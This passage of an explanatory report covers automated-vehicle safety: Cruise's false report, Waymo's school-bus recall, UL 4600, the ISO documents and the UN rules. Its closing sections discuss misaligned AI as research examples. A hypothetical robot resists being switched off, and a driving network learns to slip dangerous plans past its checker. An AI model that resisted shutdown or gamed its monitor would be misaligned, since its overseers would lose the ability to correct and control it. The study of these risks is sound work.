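In the criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). It agreed to pay $500,000 and to report on its compliance for three years. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

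Even the number of earlier injuries is uncertain. Quinn Emanuel repeated Cruise's statement that this was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counted five pedestrian collisions, three with injuries, in reports from Cruise. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

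### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis began stopping or slowing for these buses and then driving on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

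Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some cars waiting for a school bus, the software now calculated that the car was blocking the bus, and the car moved. The older feature had not caused this before, so testing it alone would probably have missed the problem, and engineers had to test it together with the new predictions.

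The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo found it through its own monitoring but recognized its significance only later. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus and down its other side, near children who were getting off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast a video of this. That coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The opening notice, also titled *ODI Resume* (2025), lists one media report and no complaints from the manufacturer or the public, but NHTSA judged from Waymo's mileage that other incidents were likely.

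Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying an increase in how often its cars passed stopped buses. This is how an indicator should work, even if Waymo called it something else. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying still for the bus over getting out of its way. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

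Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers at this task, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November and asked Waymo to stay away from schools when children were arriving or leaving. Some of the cars in those incidents may not have had the update yet, but Waymo had updated every car nearly two months before the Austin incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating.

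In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew about had happened after the repair. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

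Neither fact shows whether the repair worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, but roughly 36 school weeks passed between the repair and the new inquiry. At constant mileage, most incidents would come after the repair even if it had cut the weekly rate by 70%. Citations are also a poor measure, because a car gets one only if somebody catches the violation. A useful measure would be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, for each software version. NHTSA has not published even the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

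Still, the later incidents are strong evidence that the update did not solve the problem. Either the first diagnosis was incomplete or the cars have another fault that has the same result.

Waymo responded more cautiously to a different fault, in freeway construction zones. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it stopped driving on freeways until it had new software and operating procedures, and began to return on 25 June 2026. Waymo mentions no similar restriction near schools in its account of the school-bus recall.

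### Can outsiders check the indicators?

People outside Waymo could see a robotaxi drive past a bus, and they pressed the company to explain it. But they can't see most leading indicators, such as a car losing track of a pedestrian for a second when nothing happens as a result. The only record of such an event is usually in the company's own data, which UL 4600 lets it keep private.

Sandhaus and colleagues asked their twelve interviewees why companies keep such data to themselves. Technical difficulties mattered less than the lack of any reason to share. A set of crashes and near-crashes takes a lot of work to assemble, and it contains knowledge about the company's models and how it improves them. Sharing can be contentious even between teams in the same company. Twelve interviews can't establish how common each motive is, but the motives are consistent with the datasets companies do release,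 which mostly contain ordinary driving.

Sandhaus and colleagues propose that companies, regulators and researchers agree on which safety knowledge should be public. For example, companies could contribute dangerous road scenarios to a shared simulator without revealing how their software handles them. Universities could also hold data for the companies.

Safety performance indicators suit this kind of division. A company could publish the claim, the limit, the number of breaches, the distance driven and the software version without disclosing its models or video. Outsiders could then repeat the calculation for the 18 missed pedestrians. They would also notice if a company raised a limit after crossing it.

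They still couldn't tell whether the company had counted all the misses. To check that, someone independent would need to examine a sample of the original recordings, including some in which the company had found nothing wrong. The Cruise crash is a good reason to insist on this, because Cruise had the recording and still sent NHTSA two written reports that left out the dragging.

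## From voluntary documents to international standards and law, 2020 to 2026

A company that follows UL 4600 can keep its recordings and safety case private. The white paper imposed no obligations, but ISO later turned it into a technical report and then into a specification with requirements. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules under which an authority reviews a manufacturer's safety case, though they did not yet bind any country at the end of the year.

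### From white paper to technical report

The white paper's eleven companies applied to ISO in September 2019. Fifteen months later, ISO published the result as *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), or ISO/TR 4804. Its table of contents is largely the same as the white paper's. ISO kept the twelve principles, the twenty elements, the annex on neural networks and the thirteen capabilities, with the same codes from FS_1 to FD_6. It also kept the four imaginary products but renamed them. The Highway Pilot, for example, became a "motorway chauffeur system". *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* covers both documents but does not describe the ISO report because the two are so similar.

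ISO did alter the white paper's goal of a positive risk balance. In the introduction to its report, it named that goal alongside the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen point out that the white paper defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but doesn't clearly explain how this relates to a positive risk balance. A car can achieve one without the other, for instance if it is safer overall but often fails to detect wheelchair users.

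The companies had asked for a technical report, the weakest kind of ISO document. It gives information but contains no requirements, so a company can't conform to it. A technical specification contains requirements, but ISO uses it for subjects that are still developing and expects to revise the text. A full International Standard, such as ISO 26262, has to pass a wider vote of national standards bodies. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

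### What the 2025 specification changed

In April 2025 ISO withdrew the report and replaced it with ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083.

| | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 111 pages | 158 pages |
| Requirements | None | Objectives and requirements for each stage |
| Goal | Positive risk balance and no unreasonable risk | Risk acceptance criteria, with a "quantitative risk balance" as one example |
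| Capabilities and elements | The core of the method | "Example solutions" |
| Annex on AI | 12 pages on neural networks | 17 pages on AI safety |

The white paper's main contribution, its chain from principles to capabilities to elements, is no longer central to the method. ISO now requires a company to complete certain steps, such as defining how much risk is acceptable, and offers the older material as one way to complete them. This brings the ISO document much closer to UL 4600. It also leaves a similar gap, because a company that defines its own criterion can choose one that is easy to meet.

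ISO's definition of a safety case closely follows the British defence standard from which UL 4600 took its own. But the claim there is only that a vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety", which is a little weaker than claiming that it is safe.

The definition of a minimal risk condition also changed. Wood and colleagues included limited operation, whereas ISO now requires a "stable, stopped condition". A Highway Pilot that slows to 80 km/h because of a dirty camera would therefore not have reached a minimal risk condition. An ISO note adds that the term includes the avoidance of unreasonable risk. On a strict reading, a car stranded in a motorway lane at night would not qualify either, and engineers would need another term for a stop that is only the least bad option.

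The most useful additions cover matters outside the car. ISO gives examples of user training, instructions for first responders and ways to organize a robotaxi service. A separate chapter covers operation after release, including how to manage crashes and software changes. Cruise's handling of its San Francisco crash shows the need for guidance on managing crashes.

ISO exempts any system that was in operation or under development before it published ISO/TS 5083. Automated driving systems take years to develop, so the exemption probably covers almost every one on the road in 2026. In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, Ward calls the document the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems. His employer, the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, led the British delegation and has a commercial interest in the subject. The document is not yet a full standard,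 and ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, seven months after publishing it.

The 2019 white paper by Wood and colleagues dealt with test scenarios in part of one chapter. The bibliography of *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists five ISO documents on that subject alone, covering vocabulary, an evaluation framework, operational design domains, scenario categories and test case generation.

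### Who uses UL 4600?

A company that mentions UL 4600 may have borrowed some of its ideas, had its own engineers assess a safety case against it, or had an independent assessor do so. It can be hard to tell from an announcement which of these the company did. Only an assessment against the whole standard is evidence that the company conforms.

Aurora, which had a seat on the UL 4600 panel, has been among the most open developers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) cites its announcement of a "first-ever Safety Case Framework" for both trucks and passenger cars. The announcement is good evidence that Aurora organizes its safety work around claims and evidence, but not that anyone has checked the finished case against UL 4600.

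A seat on the panel that helped to approve the standard is even weaker evidence. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora in a deal announced in December 2020, and Argo AI closed in 2022, so neither of these panel members ever ran a large driverless service under the standard.

Companies can keep their UL 4600 assessments private, so outsiders can't count how many conform. A February 2026 letter to NHTSA is an indirect sign that few traditional carmakers had adopted the standard's approach by then. In it, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, objected to a proposed rule that would require claims, arguments and evidence. The Alliance said that manufacturers had organized their existing safety work differently and that refitting it would impose "substantial costs". Those costs would be small for a company that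 already had a UL 4600 safety case.

### Two UN texts with different legal force

The proposed rule came from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for cars. A working group of regulators, industry representatives and technical experts had been drafting rules for automated driving since 2019, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Because countries belong to different treaties, the group produced two texts with the same technical basis.

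The first is a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty. The European Union, Japan and South Korea are among the parties that apply such regulations. Their authorities approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, and each accepts the others' approvals. The second is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into law.

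The forum adopted the global text on 24 June 2026, as Gardner reports in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 treaty that the draft of the binding regulation, provisionally numbered 185, would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, a period that ends in late January 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

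#### What the manufacturer has to show

Both texts apply from Level 3 upwards. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global text. From the accounts of Sidley, Inside Global Tech and the Alliance, a manufacturer's route to approval looks roughly like this:

1. It describes the operational design domain, including the roads, speed limits, weather and other traffic the system can handle.
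2. It runs a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, which outsiders audit.
3. It tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and shows that the simulations are credible.
4. It writes a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and has it independently reviewed.
5. An authority assesses the case and may run tests of its own.
6. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles, reports serious events and uses what it learns to update its list of hazards.

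The car must also store data about its automated driving in a standard format so that others can retrieve it. Investigators would then depend less on the company's account of a crash, which would help with part of the problem that UL 4600 leaves open.

The NTSB had recommended this kind of safety management system to Uber in 2019, after the death in Tempe. According to the Alliance, the draft also required a car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance objected that help may take a long time to arrive in some places. That is a fair concern on a fast road, but the rule would have forbidden the Cruise car from making the movement that dragged the woman in San Francisco.

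The texts have few fixed tests. Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Much therefore depends on how authorities interpret the texts. A guidance document is meant to make their interpretations consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that experts were still reviewing a revised draft in September 2026.

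According to the same session reports, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Others replied that the draft already treats animals as relevant to driving, and asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. They agreed to return to the subject in July. UL 4600 counts an animal's death as a loss, while ISO/TS 5083 defines harm only as injury to people.

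### A careful driver instead of an average one

The UN texts differ from the white paper on how well a car has to drive. The Alliance quotes the UN draft as requiring performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Wood and colleagues aimed only for better driving than the average, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

Suppose such people do 10% of all driving and crash five times as often per kilometre as everyone else. If *r* is the crash rate of the careful drivers, the average rate is

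0.9 × *r* + 0.1 × 5*r* = 1.4*r*.

A car that matched the average driver would crash 40% more often than a careful driver, and would have to cut its crash rate by 29% to match the careful driver. A car that met O'Brien's target of being twice as safe as the average would have a rate of 0.7*r*, 30% lower than the careful driver's. These figures are invented, but the careful driver is always a harder standard to meet than the average driver.

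The new benchmark can also apply to a single event. An assessor can ask whether a careful person would have sped up, as the Cruise car did, while a pedestrian was still walking through its lane. Two assessors might disagree about the answer, but they would not need millions of kilometres of data to reach one, as they would to judge whether a car is safer than the average driver.

### Where the law stood in December 2026

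| Place | Instrument | Status | What the company must provide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parties to the 1958 treaty | UN Regulation, draft No. 185 | Objection period runs until late January 2027 | Audited management system, safety case, test evidence, monitoring |
| Parties to the 1998 treaty | Global Technical Regulation | Adopted in June 2026, but a template only | The same, once a country adopts it |
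| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Evidence for approval before sale |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with detailed rules to follow | Evidence that the vehicle meets the safety principles |
| United States | SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) | Introduced in February 2026 | No federal duty to submit a safety case under existing rules |
| China | National regulation based on the UN draft | In preparation when China described it to the forum | The UN draft's provisions, plus more detailed ones |

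The EU had acted first with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which set procedures for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The EU had amended it by March 2026. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU is expected to add the new UN regulation to its approval system soon after adoption.

Britain's Act uses almost the same benchmark as the UN. The government must write safety principles under which authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Later regulations will specify much of what a company has to submit, and in 2025 the government planned to have the whole scheme in operation in the second half of 2027.

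In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which by law must be objective. A safety case fits this system badly because somebody has to judge its argument. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the UN draft, partly to decide how the draft might relate to future American rules. The United States supported the text, but Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly" won't copy it into domestic law. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act would expand NHTSA's authority over these vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

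China's corresponding national regulation may end up more demanding than the global one. China's representative told the UN forum that it was based on the global draft but had "additional and more detailed provisions", according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs.

### Would early rules freeze the technology?

The Alliance supported adopting the global text but opposed much of what it would mean in American law. In its letter, the Alliance made the developers' case well, warning that extensive documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow the repeated updates that improve these systems.

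Waymo's school-bus recall is a much better argument for approving urgent repairs quickly than for leaving updates unreviewed. If Waymo had needed fresh approval for its repair, the faulty software might have stayed on the road longer. But an update caused the fault, and an outside reviewer might have asked how that update would interact with older features.

The Alliance also argues that nobody can yet measure whether a car drives like a competent and careful person. It quotes NHTSA's admission in January 2025 that the "data, methods, and metrics" for performance standards do not yet exist. This is a serious objection to a rule that expects manufacturers to certify themselves. But the Alliance's proposed interim standard, the absence of unreasonable risk, has no numerical threshold either. The Alliance also wants objective tests before binding rules, which in practice would delay those rules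 until the tests exist.

The Alliance makes a stronger objection when it claims that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. Leveson had raised much the same problem years earlier. The Alliance would prefer NHTSA to audit documents and concentrate on enforcement after release. That would require fewer experts before launch, but some weak arguments would be found only after the cars were carrying passengers.

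In an American lawsuit, an injured person's lawyers could demand to see a company's safety case, which is a detailed record of the risks the company knew about. The Alliance wants to prevent courts from treating internal safety analyses as admissions. With that protection, engineers might well write more candidly, which would make safety cases more useful to the people who check them. But injured people might lose their best evidence that a company had known about a danger and accepted it.

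### Did voluntary standards delay binding ones?

Critics of voluntary standards suspect that companies write them to delay compulsory ones. The NTSB's count after the Tempe crash showed that purely voluntary safety reporting had a poor record. American industry was still warning against "premature codification" in 2026, nearly seven years after the white paper.

The UN working group started in 2019, the same year as the white paper, and the EU had a binding regulation by August 2022, which doesn't fit a simple story of delay. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen helped write the white paper and sell cars on both sides of the Atlantic, so the same voluntary documents were available to European and American regulators. The difference between Europe and the United States probably has more to do with their legal systems and what governments wanted from them. There has been pressure for new rules in Washington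 too. According to NHTSA's *Report to Congress*, a congressional committee ordered the agency to report on its progress twice a year, partly out of concern that the United States would "cede leadership to global competitors".

Regulators also adopted much of the method engineers had developed in voluntary documents: the operational design domain, the mixture of simulation and road tests, the safety case, and monitoring after release. They may not have copied UL 4600 or the white paper, since safety cases had been part of British regulation for decades and many of the same engineers moved between the committees. But the UN texts would have been hard to write without a shared vocabulary, and the industry supplied much of it.

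Regulators refused to adopt the parts that left companies to judge themselves. An authority will review the safety case and audit the management system, and the average driver is no longer the benchmark. The international carmakers' association still told the UN forum that it was satisfied with the result, probably in part because regulators also adopted the feature of UL 4600 that suits developers best: it sets no numerical limit on risk. UN News (2026) reports the UN's hope that the rules will prevent "fragmented national approaches", but without such a limit, two authorities could still read the same safety case and reach different decisions about the same car.

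## What the three efforts left outside their scope

The documents behind the new rules left out a good deal. They list some of these gaps at the start, but others follow from their methods and are not listed.

| Document | What its writers say they leave out | What else the method leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White paper, 2019 | Misuse, data privacy, driver assistance, unsupervised machine learning, comfort, choice of route | Goals that a system learns and nobody wrote down; who bears the remaining risk; the trouble a safely stopped car causes for others |
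| UL 4600, 2020 onwards | Ethical release decisions, the ethics of the vehicle's behaviour, acceptable risk levels, the human driver's duties, most of information security | Learned goals, unless they show up as a failed claim; a limit on the risk to any one group, unless the developer sets one |
| The Partnership's charter, 2018 | Nothing | Any way to decide whether a particular system is safe |

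Most of the declared exclusions, including the white paper's exclusion of end-to-end networks, just keep the work manageable. The exclusion of misuse is harder to explain, because Wood and colleagues write in their opening pages that they do not address it. About ten pages later, they ask designers to consider foreseeable misuse that doesn't involve deliberately manipulating the system.

Falling asleep while the Highway Pilot is on is foreseeable misuse, and much of the white paper's advice on cabin sensors and handovers deals with it. Taping a photograph of open eyes over the cabin camera is manipulation, which is a problem for the cybersecurity specialists. If a thief uses a driverless car for a getaway, the car is working as designed, and the white paper doesn't require anyone to plan for it. On the most charitable reading, the opening exclusion covers only cases like the thief's, but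 Wood and colleagues don't define the term, so a company could cite the opening pages to justify ignoring sleepy drivers.

UL 4600 covers foreseeable misuse, abuse and physical damage to sensors. It mostly excludes hacking, though it requires a security plan and includes some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. It also excludes sleeping drivers, so the maker of a Level 3 car needs another source for that part of its safety argument. UL calls the standard's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

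UL 4600's exclusion of ethics sounds more serious. Underwriters Laboratories said at publication that the standard sets no requirements for ethical release decisions or for the ethics of a product's behaviour. One such decision is whether to release a car with known weaknesses now because later versions may save many lives. Koopman (2024) warns that acting on such hopes exposes people to real risk in the short term.

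Public debate about how automated cars should behave once concentrated on rare dilemmas. Lee (2024), in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, recalls a 2016 survey that asked whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle. UL 4600 leaves out such dilemmas, which probably matters little, because a car that brakes in time seldom faces them and ordinary driving involves more important ethical choices.

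### Who chooses what the car is trying to do?

Suppose planning software always picks the path with the lowest cost, where

cost = *a* × (seconds of delay) + *c* × (probability of a collision).

If *a* is 1 and *c* is 1,000,000, the car will accept up to a one-in-a-million chance of a collision to save one second. Someone has to choose *c*, or a network has to learn it from recordings of human drivers, who never specified a value.

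A risk target limits the choice of *c*, because a car with a very low *c* would crash too often. But many values of *c* may meet the target, and cars using different values would respond quite differently to a pedestrian at the kerb. Wood and colleagues leave out comfort and the fastest route as irrelevant to safety, although a car gains both by accepting more risk. When Uber delayed hard braking to avoid braking violently for false alarms, it was partly deciding how the car should feel to ride in.

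The Partnership on AI's charter treated the choice of values as an open question for users and regulators as well as developers. In the driving documents, engineers make that choice within the limits of traffic law and a risk target. This is often reasonable, since people mostly agree on what a car is for. As a result, though, a safety case can be complete even if no one outside the company has seen the value of *c*.

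### A goal nobody wrote down

A system can also learn to pursue a different goal from the one its engineers intended, even when they specified that goal correctly, as Shah, Varma and colleagues describe in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Two goals may lead to the same behaviour during training, so the training signal can't separate them. The system learns one of them, and nobody finds out which until it meets a situation where the two goals call for different behaviour.

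Bengio and colleagues' *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a simple case from a game, in which an agent earned a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level. Although the reward was correct throughout, the agent learned to go to the end of the level, which was the wrong goal once the coin could be somewhere else.

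Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a system that acts incompetently in new conditions from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. For example, a company that wants its cars to stop at every stop sign might test two networks. Network A fails to recognize 1% of the signs. Network B recognizes every sign but has learned to stop only when someone else is near the junction, which is the case at 99% of the test junctions.

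| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in the test | 1% | 1% |
| Failures in a quiet suburb where 70% of junctions are empty | 1% | 70% |
| Effect of a better camera | Fewer missed signs | A more reliable judgement that the junction is empty |

Both networks fail the same requirement by the same amount. A team following the white paper would look at the kinds of scene in which each network fails. With network B, it would probably notice that all the junctions were empty, and it could then add empty junctions to the training data. Ordinary engineering methods can therefore handle a case this simple, and Shah and colleagues classify the problem as a form of robustness failure.

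The methods are much less useful if the learned goal matches the intended one in every situation that anyone thinks to test but may differ in others. The network then meets the requirement, and neither the white paper nor UL 4600's definitions address which goal it learned.

### Fewer deaths, but more dead pedestrians

Even a car that pursues exactly the goal its makers chose can do unacceptable harm. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet that cuts road deaths by half while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. These invented figures fit their description:

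| Deaths | Human drivers | Automated cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

This fleet is a great success by the white paper's measure, positive risk balance, which compares only 50 with 100 and leaves out the rows above. Pedestrians now account for 80% of deaths instead of 20%, and most of the benefit has gone to people inside cars. Koopman and Widen (2024) call this risk transfer in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

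The German ethics commission meant its risk balance to apply alongside other requirements, such as a ban on choosing victims by their personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. Koopman and Widen complain that the industry usually singles out the risk balance and leaves out the other requirements.

An average can also hide negligence. One maker programmed its driving-automation system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a recall in the United States. Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study found that rolling stops reduced injuries overall by preventing rear-end collisions, the car would still be breaking traffic law by design. If it hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, a court could find the driving negligent even if the car had avoided rear-end collisions elsewhere.

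The argument about risk transfer is stronger than the evidence that it has happened. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department (15%) took place around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. But the district also has some of the city's heaviest emergency traffic, so robotaxis would get in the way there more often even if they drove the same way everywhere. Separating the two explanations would require the distance robotaxis drove and the number of emergency calls in each district.

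### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose redefining "acceptable" as meeting a set of safety constraints. A constraint is any limit that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system, and a positive risk balance can be one of them. Koopman's *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025) describes the change as "multi-constraint satisfaction rather than risk optimization".

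With *R*ᵢ for the risk that automated cars pose to group *i*, and *H*ᵢ for the risk from human drivers, the average test is

Σ *R*ᵢ < Σ *H*ᵢ.

One possible extra constraint is *R*ᵢ ≤ *H*ᵢ for every group. The imaginary fleet passes the first test but fails the second, because 40 is more than 20.

They widen other terms to match. Risk covers patterns of losses as well as single events, so a series of minor injuries to the same community can matter more than the same injuries considered separately. Loss includes harm to society outside the vehicle. They also prefer to write that a system "has acceptable safety" rather than call it "safe" without qualification.

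An obvious objection is that the constraint would keep the imaginary fleet off the road, even though the fleet would kill 50 fewer people for every 100 that human drivers now kill. That is a lot of deaths to allow for the sake of fairness between groups. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints may reduce the benefits of automation, possibly even its net safety.

A partial answer is that companies rarely have to choose between the car as it is and no car. If the fleet could halve its pedestrian deaths by driving more slowly near crowded pavements, it would meet the constraint and total deaths would fall to 30. A company judged only by its average has less reason to look for that change, because its figures already look excellent. Where no such change exists, someone still has to make the hard choice, even with new definitions.

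Constraints can also conflict. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car should pull out of the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby. The Cruise crash showed that a car should stay still after a collision until someone has found the injured person. A robotaxi that has just hit a pedestrian and hears a siren can't follow both rules, so somebody has to rank them in advance. The definition gives stakeholders a say but doesn't settle how they should agree, and the Partnership's charter had left roughly the same question open in 2018.

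### When a safe stop blocks a fire engine

A robotaxi that cannot determine how to proceed may stop in its lane. In the white paper's terms, it has then reached a minimal risk condition. This narrow measure of success leaves out the effect on other traffic, such as a fire engine that has to take another route because the robotaxi is in its way.

Emergency responders in San Francisco had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work by August 2023, and the fire department later counted 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these cases had harmed a person, but they delayed crews and took up the attention of people needed elsewhere. One robotaxi dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street, and another drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

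Risk per vehicle is a poor guide to problems like these. In a fleet of 500 cars that run day and night, each car might get stranded once every 5,000 hours. If the strandings are independent, one car stops somewhere in the city about every ten hours, and the fire service can usually drive round it. If a network failure causes them all, 500 cars stop at once about every seven months, even though the rate per car is the same. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when a concert overloaded the mobile network and robotaxis stopped on a street that wasn't part of the event.

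UL 4600 comes closer than the white paper to covering this, because its safety case extends to the data networks a car depends on, and developers can treat a team of vehicles as one item. Koopman and Widen still think current terms were not primarily meant for such losses. They propose simple rules, such as avoiding a road where another robotaxi has just got stuck, rather than asking engineers to analyse a whole city, which would exceed the resources of any vehicle project.

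Their broadest example is public transport. Travelling by car is far more dangerous than by bus or train, so robotaxis that are only as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths if they attract bus passengers. The arithmetic is right, but it is hard to see why this belongs in a vehicle's safety case. Cheap petrol also draws people from buses into cars, and a city government can do more about that shift than an engineer can.

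### What safety engineers say AI researchers get wrong

How serious these gaps are depends partly on how one defines safety, and two groups of researchers disagree about that. Francis Rhys Ward described both groups in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). He had worked on assurance at York before moving to research on how AI can learn human values. One group, safety engineers, sets requirements for a real system and collects evidence that it meets them. The other worries about much more capable systems and studies how to make their goals match what people want. Ward thought each group had something to learn from the other.

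The engineers' main argument is that nobody can test a safety claim that has no limits. For example, a team can measure whether a car stops within 25 metres from 50 km/h on a wet road, but an assessor couldn't say what evidence would count against the claim that the car is safe in general. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

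Khlaaf therefore wants to extend the operational design domain from cars to AI at large. For a car, the domain lists roads and weather. For other AI, it would list the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that discrimination might affect, and the assets at stake. Developers would assess the risk separately for each use. (How well this works for a model without a bounded use is another matter.)

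Khlaaf also accuses AI researchers of confusing system requirements, which describe what people want a system to do, with safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause while doing it. Engineers keep the two apart. For an automated car, one system requirement is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that reaches the correct lane by cutting in front of others meets the system requirement but fails the safety requirement.

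On this view, making an AI system follow human values is only a special kind of system requirement. Khlaaf writes that treating it as safety has let developers "abdicate safety", because harm can come from the intention itself. For example, the fleet that kills more pedestrians still achieved its makers' goal of reducing deaths overall.

This is also a criticism of functional safety, which treats a system as safe if it faithfully implements its design. Engineers also disagree about boundaries. Khlaaf wants a defined domain so that developers can assess risk, while Koopman and Widen remove the "given environment" from their definition of a safety case because a driverless car must also cope in places its makers never planned for. The two positions are compatible if the domain limits what the evidence covers but not the company's responsibility.

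Safety engineers also count losses other than injuries. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts a hazard analysis method that starts from anything stakeholders value and could lose. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that design choices in a model can never secure safety alone, because safety depends just as much on the people and institutions around the model. For example, improving the driving network would not have fixed Cruise's failure to tell regulators about the dragging.

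### What alignment researchers think the engineers presuppose

Ward illustrates the other view with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries. A safety engineer would fit the robot with an emergency stop button and test whether it works, while an alignment researcher would ask whether the robot will let anyone reach the button.

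The white paper separates safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. A capable system with the wrong goal does not fit this division because it is part of the product, like a faulty sensor, but may search for ways around a safeguard, as an attacker would.

This matters for the doer/checker design. Suppose again that a checker misses one dangerous plan in 1,000, but that training has rewarded the driving network for getting plans past it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* different dangerous plans gets through is

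1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 63% for 1,000 plans and more than 99% for 5,000. The checker is as good as before, but the network no longer makes its mistakes at random. It doesn't need to intend any harm for this to happen, only to learn from whatever the checker lets through.

Engineers can keep a car's neural network from learning to get around its checker by keeping the checker out of training and stopping the network from learning once it is on the road. This approach is sound for cars but weaker for a system that can work out for itself what its safeguards detect. Alignment researchers argue that a list of component requirements is not enough for such a system, because it assumes that the system is trying to meet them.

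### Where the two sides really disagree

Some of the dispute is about a word. Khlaaf writes that alignment should not even count as a subset of safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) puts it inside an ordinary risk equation,

risk = vulnerability × exposure × hazard,

and gives alignment the job of reducing the hazard, for instance by removing a tendency to deceive or to seek power. These two positions contradict each other as written. But if alignment means that a system does what its maker intends, Khlaaf is right that this doesn't make it safe for others. If it means that the system has no aim of deceiving its operators, then alignment removes a hazard, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe removing hazards as the first line of defence in safety engineering.

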